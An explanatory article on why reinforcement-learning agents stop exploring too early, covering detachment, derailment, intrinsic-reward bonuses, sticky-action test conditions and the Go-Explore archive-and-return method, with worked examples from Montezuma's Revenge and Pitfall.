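# Why reinforcement-learning agents stop exploring too soon: detachment, derailment and premature convergence

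## How agents explore and why Montezuma's Revenge was hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour, without ever being shown the right answer. To do well, it has to divide its time between exploitation, which means repeating whatever has brought the most reward so far, and exploration, which means trying something else in case it brings more. An agent that explores too little can settle on a behaviour that brings a small reward and never find one that brings a large reward.

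Researchers disagree about why agents stop exploring too soon. Some think agents lose their way back to promising places, some that the usual exploration bonuses are badly designed, some that the task's own reward is misleading, and some that the learning rule makes agents commit to a strategy too early. Much of the evidence comes from two 1980s Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Agents that played many other Atari games at a human level scored almost nothing on either.

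### The learning loop

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard description for Atari. At every step the agent is in a state, which is the current situation of its environment, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward. In an Atari game the agent sees the screen, its actions are joystick moves and button presses, and the reward is the change in score. An episode runs from the start of a game to its end, usually the loss of the last life.

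An agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. In modern systems, a neural network computes those probabilities. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Most algorithms discount later rewards. A reward that arrives i steps from now is multiplied by γ^(i−1), where γ is a number slightly below 1. The choice of γ matters when rewards are far apart. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight, compared with about 74% when γ = 0.999.

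Two families of algorithm appear throughout the literature. DQN (deep Q-network), the DeepMind system that made Atari a standard benchmark, learns to estimate the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods such as A3C and PPO adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected.

In both families the agent learns only from data that its own policy collects, so a poor policy collects poor data, which keeps the policy poor. By contrast, a program that learns to classify photographs gets the same photographs however bad its current guesses are. Suppose an agent's policy turns left at a fork in 999 episodes out of 1,000. The agent then has only one episode of evidence about the right-hand path, and if that episode happens to end badly, the next adjustment may make right turns even rarer.

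### Ways of exploring

The simplest remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule, which DQN uses. The agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.05, one action in twenty is random.

Policy-gradient agents usually need no separate exploration rule, because their policy gives each action a probability and they sample from it. If the policy gives "jump" a probability of 0.2, the agent jumps a fifth of the time. This exploration fades as training proceeds, because learning shifts probability towards the actions that have earned reward.

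An entropy bonus slows that down. The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over actions. It is the sum of −p ln p over all actions, where p is each action's probability. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, and one that splits it 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.06. Adding a small multiple of the entropy to the training objective discourages the policy from becoming one-sided. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that A3C does not "produce any sensible results" without such a term.

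All of these mechanisms vary what the agent does from moment to moment, and none of them takes account of where the agent has already been. Intrinsic reward does. The algorithm pays the agent a bonus for novelty on top of the reward from the task, so that the agent maximises the sum of the two. The classic version counts visits: an agent that enters a state for the nth time receives a bonus of

1/√n.

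With a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit, an agent receives 1 on the first visit to a place, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. If an agent is at a junction between a corridor it has visited 99 times and a doorway it has visited three times, with no task reward in either direction, the bonus for the doorway is five times as large. The agent therefore learns to prefer the doorway, and the preference fades as visits to it accumulate. The square root is used because uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as observations come in, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a place. Some researchers have used 1/n instead, which falls much faster, reaching 0.01 by the hundredth visit. When Bellemare and colleagues compared the two in A3C across 60 Atari games, the 1/√n bonus performed best after 200 million frames.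 They suspected that the 1/n bonus fades too abruptly.

Direct counting works only where states recur. Atari screens almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Bellemare and colleagues instead used a statistical model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. They derived a "pseudo-count" from how much that probability rises after the screen appears once more. The pseudo-count can be well above zero for a screen the agent has never seen, if it resembles familiar ones.

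### Sparse and deceptive rewards

Random actions and entropy bonuses are enough for many tasks. Bellemare and colleagues count Space Invaders among them, because a player who fires at random soon hits something. These methods work less well when the reward is sparse, arriving only after a long sequence of right actions. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that has to find the coffee machine and receives a reward only on reaching it. Until the robot first reaches the machine, it gets no reward on any path through the house, so it can't use reward to tell which paths are better.

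An engineer might try to help by rewarding the robot for every metre it gets closer to the machine. This reward is frequent, but it can be deceptive, meaning that its short-term gains lead away from the best behaviour. If the machine is behind a wall, the robot walks up to the wall and stays there, because the way round begins with steps that increase the distance. Researchers call a task with a sparse reward, a deceptive reward or both a hard-exploration problem.

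As rewards become sparser, the time needed to find one by random exploration grows very fast. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates this with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. At each of N positions, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it gets there. A random agent needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the end once, which is about a thousand steps for ten positions and about a million for twenty.

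### The two games

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through the rooms of an Aztec pyramid, collecting keys and treasure. The first level of the Atari version has 24 rooms. The player earns the first points by reaching a key in the opening room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves this takes: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over a rolling skull, and climb up another ladder to the key. The player must then go back across the room to open one of two doors.

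Salimans and Chen write the probability of getting the key as the product of five probabilities, one for each main obstacle. If each were one in ten, the product would be one in 100,000. They put the actual rate for random play at about one reward every half a million steps. Later rewards are harder to reach than the key. They are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018).

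The game also contains a deceptive reward. According to Burda and colleagues, the first level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The room that completes the level lies behind two doors. Opening any door earns points immediately, so an agent can raise its score by using its keys on the first doors it reaches, but it then has too few left to finish the level.

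Pitfall is even harder. The player searches 255 jungle rooms for treasure, but they contain only 32 positive rewards. Many actions also lose the player a few points (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019, *Go-Explore*). An agent therefore receives many small penalties long before it finds its first treasure, and standard agents learn to do almost nothing.

### Scores before 2019

DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, though it probably found the key at some point. Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames, so 200 million frames hold 50 million decisions. At the rate Salimans and Chen give, a purely random player would have picked up the key about a hundred times in that many decisions. DQN may well have found it less often, because it only mixed a few random actions into a fixed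 habit. Burda and colleagues likewise report that a random agent gets the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, so the early failures were "not necessarily a failure of exploration". Part of the difficulty was learning from such rare successes.

Later algorithms without intrinsic reward did score some points, but with up to 22 billion frames of experience they reached 2,500 or less, and none completed the first level. Intrinsic reward brought larger gains. Bellemare and colleagues trained a DQN agent with a pseudo-count bonus, and after 50 million frames it had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus. By 100 million frames it averaged 3,439 points, and one run reached 6,600. In 2018 Burda and colleagues replaced counts with a different measure of novelty, random network distillation, and their agent averaged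 8,152 points. A month later *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) set a new record with a novelty bonus that used a learned estimate of the player character's position on the screen.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no intrinsic reward | 0.02 | −84 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| PPO, no intrinsic reward | 2,497 | 0 | Burda and colleagues |
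| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 | Burda and colleagues |
| Best average with intrinsic reward before Go-Explore | about 11,500 | 0 or less | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | Burda and colleagues |
| Human expert | 34,900 | not given | Ecoffet and colleagues |

By late 2018, agents with a novelty bonus beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge, but experts averaged about three times as many points as the best agent. The agents of Burda and colleagues completed the first level only occasionally. On Pitfall, the bonus brought no points.

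### Sticky actions and other test conditions

These scores come from different tests, and the choice of test can affect a score more than the choice of algorithm. This is mainly because the Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same sequence of actions from the start always produces the same game. An algorithm can therefore score well by memorising one good sequence and replaying it without looking at the screen.

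Machado and colleagues built an algorithm that does this, called the Brute, and compared it with DQN. On the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN 3,501. They then introduced sticky actions, a test condition in which the game has a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 and DQN's to 3,123, and the pattern was similar on the other four games they tried. Sticky actions break memorised routes because they can delay any change of action. If a route contains twenty changes, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about one in 300.

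An older safeguard makes the agent wait a random number of frames, up to 30, before the game begins. This shifts the timing of enemies and hazards but leaves everything after the start deterministic. Salimans and Chen used a recorded human game to help train a network on Montezuma's Revenge and reported a score of 74,500 points. Random waiting at the start did not significantly hurt the network's performance, but under sticky actions it averaged about 10,000 points.

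That is an extreme case, since the agent had practised along a single recorded route. In experiments with *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead. So sticky actions mostly hurt agents that rely on determinism, and they can leave the ranking of other agents unchanged.

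Scores also depend on other settings. When Bellemare and colleagues trained A3C with their bonus on Montezuma's Revenge under sticky actions, the agent averaged 1,127 points if an episode lasted for the whole game and 142 if each lost life ended the episode. Experimenters also differ over whether to offer the agent all 18 joystick actions or only those that have an effect in the game at hand; *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) argues for a common standard and uses all 18. Some experimenters report the best run and others the average. For their 2021 comparison, Ecoffet and colleagues excluded work that lacked results under sticky actions or reported only a maximum score. Researchers still disagreed after that comparison about whether an algorithm may train in the deterministic game and meet sticky actions only in the final test.

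### Three names for failure

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed in 2019 that detachment and derailment were major reasons agents with intrinsic reward did no better on these games. Premature convergence is an older and more general term.

- Detachment: the agent loses track of a frontier (visited states next to parts of the environment it has not yet explored) and no longer tries to reach it, although unexplored ground remains there.
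- Derailment: the agent fails to get back to a known state because its exploratory actions disturb the way there.
- Premature convergence: the agent settles on an inferior behaviour before it has tried better ones often enough to learn them.

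## The view that agents lose their way back

Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, hypothesised that agents with a novelty bonus often find promising places but then fail to return to them. They stated this more strongly over time. In a 2018 blog post, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, they named only detachment, which they considered "a major weakness" of such agents. In 2019 they added derailment and listed the two as root causes of failure "amongst other issues". By 2021 they hypothesised that detachment and derailment were together the "main impediment" to effective exploration.

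Many states in a hard-exploration game are so far from the start that random actions would not reach them in hundreds of billions of frames. On this view, an agent has to get there in stages: it learns the way to one place, explores a little beyond it, and learns that way too. Each stage depends on getting back to where the last one ended. An agent can fail to get back because it no longer tries (detachment) or because it tries but does not arrive (derailment).

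### Detachment and the two mazes

The group explains detachment with a thought experiment. An agent guided only by a novelty bonus starts every episode between the entrances of two mazes, one to the west and one to the east. To put numbers on the example, suppose each maze is a corridor of 100 cells and the nth visit to a cell gives a bonus of 1/√n.

1. By chance the agent enters the West maze first. Every new cell pays 1, so the agent learns to go further in, and after many episodes it can walk the first 50 cells. By then it has visited each of them about 400 times, and each pays only 1/√400 = 0.05.
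2. The policy is still partly random, and in some episodes the agent wanders into the East maze. New cells there also pay 1, and they are right next to the start. The next new cell in the West maze is 51 steps away, so with γ = 0.99 its bonus counts for only about 0.6. The agent learns to go east.
3. It explores the whole East maze. While it does so, its network loses the route through the West maze.
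4. Eventually the cells of the East maze pay 0.05 as well. Cell 51 of the West maze would still pay 1, but the policy no longer reaches it, and the 50 cells on the way pay no more than the cells in the East.

In a real run, the last cells before the frontier would have fewer visits and give somewhat more reward, but the agent would have to reach them first.

The third step relies on catastrophic forgetting, a well-known weakness of neural networks. A network stores what it learns in one set of weights, so training on new data can overwrite what it learned from old data. The agent trains on data its own policy collects, so during its long stay in the East maze it gets no data from the West maze that would help it retain the old route.

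In this example, detachment occurs only if the network forgets the route and the bonuses along it fade. If the network had retained the route, the agent could walk to cell 50 at any time and step into cell 51. If the bonuses had not faded, the agent could relearn the route as it first did, by following them from cell to cell. With both gone, it has to relearn a 50-cell route with almost no reward for doing so. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that an agent that needed the bonus to find a frontier the first time will fail to find it again.

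The large bonus at cell 51 can't help, because the agent receives it only on arrival. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) counts this as a separate limitation of intrinsic reward, which it calls reactivity. An algorithm can reward a state only after the agent has observed it, and by then the state is no longer new. So the agent learns to value places where it recently found something new, which may not be next to anything it hasn't seen.

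The group compares such an agent to a person searching a dark house with a flashlight. The person moves the narrow beam towards whatever looks interesting at its edge, and the search stalls if nothing interesting is left in the beam, even if whole rooms remain dark.

By 2021 the group had widened the definition to cover agents without a novelty bonus. They consider detachment "almost guaranteed" for these agents, because they stop visiting under-explored places as soon as another place brings more reward. Agents with a bonus are most at risk when there are several frontiers at once. The opening room of Montezuma's Revenge has two doors, so agents face this kind of choice from the start. But the two mazes are hypothetical and show only that detachment can happen. Experiments are needed to measure how often it happens in the actual game.

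### Derailment

An agent that is still rewarded for reaching a distant state may fail to get there because of its own exploration. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, agents with intrinsic reward explore by two mechanisms. One is random variation in the actions or the network's parameters, which leads the agent to new states. The other is the bonus, which rewards it for returning to them. But the random variation continues during the return and can throw the agent off course.

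Suppose that reaching a place takes 200 right actions and that at each step there is a 1% chance of a random action that ruins the attempt. The chance of arriving is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

So the agent arrives in about one episode in seven or eight. If the chance of a disruptive action is 5% per step, the probability of arriving is 0.95^200, or about one episode in 28,000. Arrival also becomes less likely with distance. At 1% per step, an agent that needs 400 right actions arrives in under 2% of episodes. In the 2018 blog post, the group likewise expected the problem to grow as the required sequence gets longer, more complex and more precise.

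This calculation assumes that one disruptive action always ends the attempt, that disruptions are independent, and that the policy is otherwise perfect. The first assumption is too pessimistic for most games. A mistimed jump over the skull in Montezuma's Revenge loses a life, but an extra step on a ladder usually does no harm, and a policy that takes the screen as input can often correct a small error. If only one random action in five is disruptive, an agent that acts randomly 5% of the time has a disruption rate of 1%. The last assumption is too optimistic, because a policy that has only just found a place makes other mistakes on the way back. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the chance of arriving still falls exponentially with the number of steps where a wrong action would end the attempt.

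Making the agent less random would help it get back to a distant place, but the agent would also explore less once it arrived. The table shows this trade-off for a place 200 actions away, assuming that every random action disrupts the return and that the episode would last another 100 steps after arrival.

| Random actions | Chance of arriving | Random actions in the 100 steps after arrival | Average per episode, counting failed journeys |
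|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 13% | 1 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.0035% | 5 | 0.0002 |

The best rate for this distance is about 0.5%, and even then the agent takes only one random action beyond the frontier every five or six episodes. If the next obstacle requires three unusual actions in a row, the chance of taking them at any given step is about one in eight million. An agent that could turn its randomness off until it reached the frontier, and then fully on, would take 100 random actions there in every episode.

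Many experimenters anneal the randomness, starting with a high rate and lowering it during training. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem. While the rate is high, the agent explores a lot but can't reach distant places that require precise actions. Once the rate is low enough for the agent to reach them reliably, it hardly explores any more. A single schedule also has to work for every frontier, near or far, including those the agent discovers late.

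The argument about noise is stronger than the two-maze example, because the arithmetic applies to any agent that acts randomly at the same rate everywhere. The group also found signs of derailment in a simulated robot-arm task. It is less clear how much derailment matters for an agent whose rate of random actions varies from place to place.

### Entropy bonuses and overconfident networks

The group's proposed solution is to explore little in familiar places and a lot in unfamiliar ones. In principle, agents that sample from their policy could do this without any added mechanism. Training would make the policy put nearly all its probability on the right action along a well-known route. In a new room, the policy would spread its probability evenly because the network has learned nothing there. The agent would then go straight to the frontier and start exploring.

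Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that this happens, because neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. They cite experiments in which many image classifiers assigned a very high probability to one label when given a picture far outside their training data. Ideally, the classifiers would have spread the probability evenly over all the labels. The group expects policies to behave similarly, so that an agent entering a new room would be nearly certain of some arbitrary action and would repeat it instead of exploring. They inferred this from image classification and did not measure the entropy of policies in new rooms.

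The usual remedy for one-sided policies is an entropy bonus, but its weight is the same along the whole route. The agent derails if the weight is too high and explores too little on arrival if it is too low, and the range between is narrow. Even a policy that picks the right action 99% of the time makes at least one mistake in 87% of episodes with 200 delicate steps.

In a later version of their own algorithm, the group made the randomness depend on progress. When the agent goes too long without reaching its current target, the algorithm divides the network's raw scores for the actions by a number e before converting them into probabilities. If the agent is t steps overdue,

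e = 1 + (0.01t)².

While the agent is on time, e is 1 and the policy is unchanged. After 100 overdue steps, e is 2, which turns a 99-to-1 preference into about 91 to 9. After 200 overdue steps, e is 5, which reduces the same preference to about 71 to 29. The rule therefore adds almost no noise while the agent is making progress, and steadily more the longer it is stuck. The group added it because policies sometimes put nearly all their probability on a few actions and stopped making progress, even with an ordinary entropy bonus.

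### Regrowing bonuses and replay buffers

Even if detachment comes from a used-up bonus, letting the bonus recover after a period of neglect may not fix it. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that "the same dynamic can just play out over and over again endlessly". The agent returns to the West maze, uses up the recovered bonus, drifts east and forgets the route again.

This reply shows only that regrowth may fail. Every return gives the agent another chance to get past cell 50, and in a world with only two mazes it would probably succeed before long. But it has to relearn the first 50 cells each time. Longer routes take longer to relearn, and with many frontiers the agent might spend most of its time relearning old routes. Whether regrowth works therefore depends on how fast the agent relearns compared with how fast it forgets, and the group offers no experiment on this.

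Dyna-Q+, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, has a bonus of this kind. The bonus for a state grows with the time since the agent's last visit, which Ady and colleagues describe as a way of getting agents to recheck places that may have changed. Dyna-Q+ also has a model of its environment, which predicts the next state and reward for any state and action. By simulating journeys with the model, the agent can learn that a long-neglected place has become valuable again before it happens to return there, and it can also recover the route. This would help a great deal in the two mazes. However, accurate models of large environments are hard to build, and most of the agents in the debate about Montezuma's Revenge had no model.

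*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) describes C-BET, a method that rewards agents for rare changes in their environment and resets its counts so that the bonus never fades. In its experiments, bonuses based on prediction error, including random network distillation, shrank quickly during training, while C-BET's bonus rose as the agent learned to interact with more objects. But agents given an ordinary count bonus with the same resets still did poorly in environments they had not trained in, so maintaining the bonus was not enough, and what it rewarded also mattered. Because this test measured transfer to new environments, it is only indirect evidence about whether an agent finds its way back to a lost frontier. Others have tried bonuses that restart in every episode, which *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents as an answer to "vanishing intrinsic rewards".

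Another possible fix is to prevent the forgetting with a replay buffer, a store of past experience on which the network continues to train. If the buffer contained enough journeys through the West maze, the network would keep the route. Ecoffet and colleagues accept this in theory but think the buffer would have to be very large, because it discards its oldest entries to make room for new ones. A buffer that holds the latest million decisions covers only 2% of a run of 50 million. If the agent spends more than a million decisions in the East maze, the buffer holds nothing about the West maze. A larger buffer would keep those memories longer, but they cite research showing that larger buffers can make training less stable. PPO, which Burda and colleagues used, has no replay buffer and discards recent experience after learning from it.

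The group also used the two concepts to sort existing algorithms, which shows that an algorithm can reduce one problem without reducing the other. Recall Traces trains a model to work backwards from valuable states and generate imagined paths to them, which the agent learns to imitate. The group thinks this reduces detachment but not derailment, because the agent still explores on the way. Bootstrapped DQN does nearly the opposite. It trains several networks on different samples of the data and follows one of them in each episode. The networks tend to agree in familiar places, so the agent behaves consistently there, but its behaviour varies between episodes in unfamiliar places, where they disagree. This is close to the familiarity-dependent exploration the group recommends, but the agent still concentrates on one area at a time and can lose track of the others.

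Bootstrapped DQN scored only 100 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that detachment may be a large part of the reason. The score is weak evidence for that. The first key alone is worth 100 points, so the agent probably seldom left the opening room and had few distant frontiers to lose. It may have had trouble finding the rewards at all, or learning from the few it found.

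The group's own remedy for forgetting is to keep an archive of visited states outside the network, where further training can't overwrite it.

### Later versions of the two concepts

Other researchers took up both terms but did not always mean the same thing by them. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, stay close to the original definitions. They attribute detachment to a distant intrinsic reward combined with catastrophic forgetting. The network has to keep correctly estimating the value of a place the agent no longer visits, which they think is hardest for algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data, such as PPO. They attribute derailment to "local dithering" along a route that requires a long sequence of specific actions.

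Aubret and colleagues also treat detachment as a case of a wider problem, in which intrinsic reward is itself sparse and the agent has to explore to find it. This can happen without any forgetting, so a cure for forgetting would solve only part of the problem. For example, if an agent pushes a button and sees the effect only much later, the novelty bonus arrives too late to teach it much about the button. For detachment, they propose research on hierarchical exploration, in which a high-level part of the agent sets goals for a lower-level part. For derailment, they propose research on agents that go to a frontier without randomness before exploring from it.

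*Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022) merges detachment and derailment into a single "detachment-derailment problem". An agent gets close to something important, the episode ends, and in the next episode all the decisions that led there seem less novel. The bonus then pushes the agent towards alternatives, although it was on the right track. This version doesn't involve forgetting or random disturbance, so even an agent with a perfect memory could turn away. *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021), by contrast, defines detachment purely as forgetting the way back because of exploration elsewhere.

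These differences affect which remedy would work. If the fading bonus is the main cause, a better bonus might be enough, and the agent would need no archive. But if the main cause is forgetting, the agent would keep having to relearn routes it once knew, even with a better bonus. The original account includes both causes, which makes it harder to refute, because it is compatible with either remedy failing on its own.

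Ady and colleagues describe a simpler way to lose a frontier. An agent can repeatedly visit the states beside an unexplored area until their bonus is gone, without ever taking the action that leads into it. This can happen by chance, even without a second maze. They also question whether losing a frontier is always a failure. They are interested in specific curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of information, and a learner with that aim doesn't need to cover every frontier. In a very large world no learner could, so it has to choose which unknowns to pursue. Losing a frontier is more serious in Montezuma's Revenge, because the only room that completes the first level may lie beyond it.

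## Go-Explore, the archive-and-return method

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to rule out detachment and derailment. Its archive of visited states keeps the agent from losing track of a frontier. The agent returns to a stored state before it starts exploring, so random actions can't divert it on the way.

The best-known version has two phases. In the exploration phase, the algorithm searches for a high-scoring sequence of actions without using a neural network. In the robustification phase, a network learns from such sequences how to play well even when the game is partly random. A later version trains a network from the start.

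### The exploration loop

The archive sorts states into cells, which are groups of similar states that it treats as one entry. For each cell it holds one saved state, the sequence of actions that led there, the score at that point and a count of visits. At first it contains only the start of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues then repeat five steps:

1. Select a cell at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
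2. Return to the state saved for that cell.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, or until the episode ends.
4. Work out which cell each new state belongs to.
5. Update the archive. If a state's cell is new, add it. If the cell is already there, replace the stored state and route when the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

The weight of a cell is

W = 1/√(C_seen + 1),

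where C_seen is the number of bursts of exploration in which the agent visited the cell. Several visits within one burst of 100 actions count once. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 cells that the agent has visited in 9,999 bursts each, and one that it has just discovered. The old cells weigh 0.01 each and the new one 0.71, so the next selection picks the new cell with a probability of about 7%. The program selects 100 cells at a time and explores from them in parallel, so about seven of the next hundred bursts would start there.

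This is almost the same formula as the count bonus of 1/√n, but Go-Explore uses the count to choose where the next burst begins. A bonus has to train a network to reach a place, which works only while the network can still follow the route there. In Go-Explore, cell 50 of the West maze would stay in the archive with its route while the agent explored the East maze, and the program could select that cell at any time.

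Returning to an archived state is simple because an Atari emulator can save the complete state of a game and load it later. Loading a saved state takes no actions and can't fail. Agents that have to play their way back don't have this advantage, which led to a dispute over whether it is fair to compare them with Go-Explore.

During a burst, the agent repeats its previous action with 95% probability and otherwise picks one uniformly at random. It therefore holds each choice for about 20 actions on average, which carries it across a room, whereas independent random actions would mostly keep it near where it started.

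Go-Explore's loop resembles classical search algorithms, which keep a list of reached positions and expand them one by one. Those algorithms can remove a position from the list once they have tried every move from it. Go-Explore can't detect when a cell is exhausted, so instead of removing cells as exhausted, it selects each one less and less often.

### Three iterations in a small maze

In this example, a maze has two rows of three cells, with A, B and C along the bottom and D, E and F above them. A wall separates B from E, and all other neighbouring cells connect. The agent starts in A, and a coin in D is worth 100 points. To keep the example short, each burst has four moves, and the cell where a burst begins counts as visited.

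In the first iteration the archive holds only A, so the program selects it. The random moves are east, east, north and west, which take the agent through B, C and F to E. All four cells are new and go into the archive. Every cell now has a count of 1 and a weight of 0.71, so each has a one-in-five chance of being selected next.

In the second iteration the program selects B. The agent moves west to A, bumps into the outer wall, moves north to D, where it picks up the coin, and bumps into a wall again. The program archives D with an inefficient four-move route: east, west, a bump and north. A and B now have counts of 2 and weights of 0.58, which gives each a 14% chance of selection. The other four cells have about 18% each.

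In the third iteration the program selects A despite its lower weight, and the agent moves north, east, east and south. It reaches D in one move, and this route replaces the clumsy one. It then passes through E, F and C with 100 points, so the program records new routes to all three.

| Cell | Route after iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | After iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 moves, 0 points | 0 moves, 0 points | 0 moves, 0 points |
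| B | 1 move, 0 points | 1 move, 0 points | 1 move, 0 points |
| C | 2 moves, 0 points | 2 moves, 0 points | 4 moves, 100 points |
| D | not found | 4 moves, 100 points | 1 move, 100 points |
| E | 4 moves, 0 points | 4 moves, 0 points | 2 moves, 100 points |
| F | 3 moves, 0 points | 3 moves, 0 points | 3 moves, 100 points |

The route to C became longer because score takes priority over length. Good routes therefore spread through the archive without any learning. The rule resembles the one in MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind. The rule can also discard a useful state. If the agent had spent a key to earn those 100 points, the archive would have lost the state in which it still had the key.

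### Cells made from shrunken frames

The search depends heavily on which states share a cell. The archive would fill with near-duplicates if every frame had its own cell, and no state would count as new if all frames shared one.

The version that needs no knowledge of the game converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to width w and height h, and reduces the number of grey levels by replacing each pixel's brightness p with ⌊d·p/255⌋, where d sets the number of levels and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 8, pixels of brightness 200 and 210 both become 6. Two frames belong to the same cell if their shrunken versions are identical.

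Games differ in how much detail they display and how much of it changes, so the program tunes w, h and d as it runs. It keeps a sample of up to 10,000 frames from its exploration, tries thousands of random settings on them, and gives each setting a score:

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1).

Here n is the number of cells the setting produces from the sample, and T is a target, which Ecoffet and colleagues set at 12.5% of the number of frames. H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells. It is the entropy of that distribution divided by ln n, so it equals 1 when all cells hold the same number of frames. For a sample of 10,000 frames the target is 1,250 cells, and four possible settings would score as follows:

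| Cells produced | How the frames are spread | H | Divisor | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | evenly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,250 | half of them in one cell, the rest evenly | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 125 | evenly | 1 | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | evenly | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The penalty for too many cells has no upper limit, but too few cells can never raise the divisor above √2, or about 1.41. The formula therefore penalizes very fine cells more heavily than coarse ones.

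A run uses a single cell for its first 40,000 frames and then chooses its first setting. It searches for a new setting every 40 million frames, or sooner if the archive exceeds 50,000 cells, and converts the old entries to the new format. This tuning takes about a quarter of the exploration phase's computing time.

### Cells made from chosen features

Alternatively, the programmer can choose the features that define a cell. For Pitfall, Ecoffet and colleagues used the room and the agent's position, rounded to blocks of 8 by 16 pixels. The agent can move within an area 160 pixels square, so each room has at most 200 positions and the 255 rooms together have at most 51,000. For Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level and the keys the agent holds, including the room each key came from. Small hand-written programs extract these features from the screen. Only the archive uses them, and the network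 that later learns to play receives only the pixels.

In Montezuma's Revenge, opening the first door raises the score but uses up a key. If cells recorded only position, the higher-scoring state would replace the one that still had the key. Including keys in the cell definition protects against this deceptive reward by keeping both states in the archive.

The features also allow a better choice of where to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, the group adds a location bonus to the usual weight W:

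(2 − h)/10 + k.

Here, h is the number of cells immediately to the left and right that are already in the archive. A cell with a missing neighbour is probably at a frontier. The value of k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at a given location and 0 for the others. A cell visited in 99 bursts has W = 0.1. Its weight rises to 0.3 if both neighbours are missing, and to 1.1 if both are present but it holds the most keys. The program then multiplies the total by 0.1 for every level the cell lies below the highest level reached so far, which concentrates the search on the newest level.

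These extra weights made the search much faster, but the search also reached the end of level 3 without them. The group found no comparable weights that substantially helped on Pitfall.

### The backward algorithm

The exploration phase produces a list of joystick moves. Like the Brute's memorised games, the list fails as soon as sticky actions delay a jump. The robustification phase turns the list into a policy that reacts to what is on the screen, using a method that Salimans and Chen developed for learning from a recorded human game.

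The backward algorithm starts the agent near the end of a recorded human game and trains it with an ordinary method such as PPO. An attempt succeeds if the agent scores at least as much from that point as the human player did. When at least 20% of attempts succeed, the algorithm moves the starting point a little earlier. It repeats this until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

To learn to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent starts right in front of it, a single jump away. Once it can make that jump reliably, it starts halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and finally at the normal start. Each new starting point adds only a short stretch to learn, and completing it brings the agent to a part of the game it has already mastered.

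In the blind cliff walk, an agent that learns backwards needs on the order of N steps at each of N positions, for a total of N² instead of 2^N. For 20 positions, that is about 400 steps instead of a million. Salimans and Chen confirmed the quadratic growth experimentally on this toy problem. On Montezuma's Revenge, they found it crucial to move the starting point only when the agent was ready, and a schedule fixed in advance did not give good results.

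The agent's reward is the game score, so it does not have to copy the recording. In Montezuma's Revenge it beat its demonstration's 71,500 points by collecting more diamonds, and it used a key that reappears after some time, which the two researchers hadn't known about. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall. The agent rarely reaches exactly the states in the recording, so it has to handle similar ones, and the researchers suspected that the visuals of these two games made this harder.

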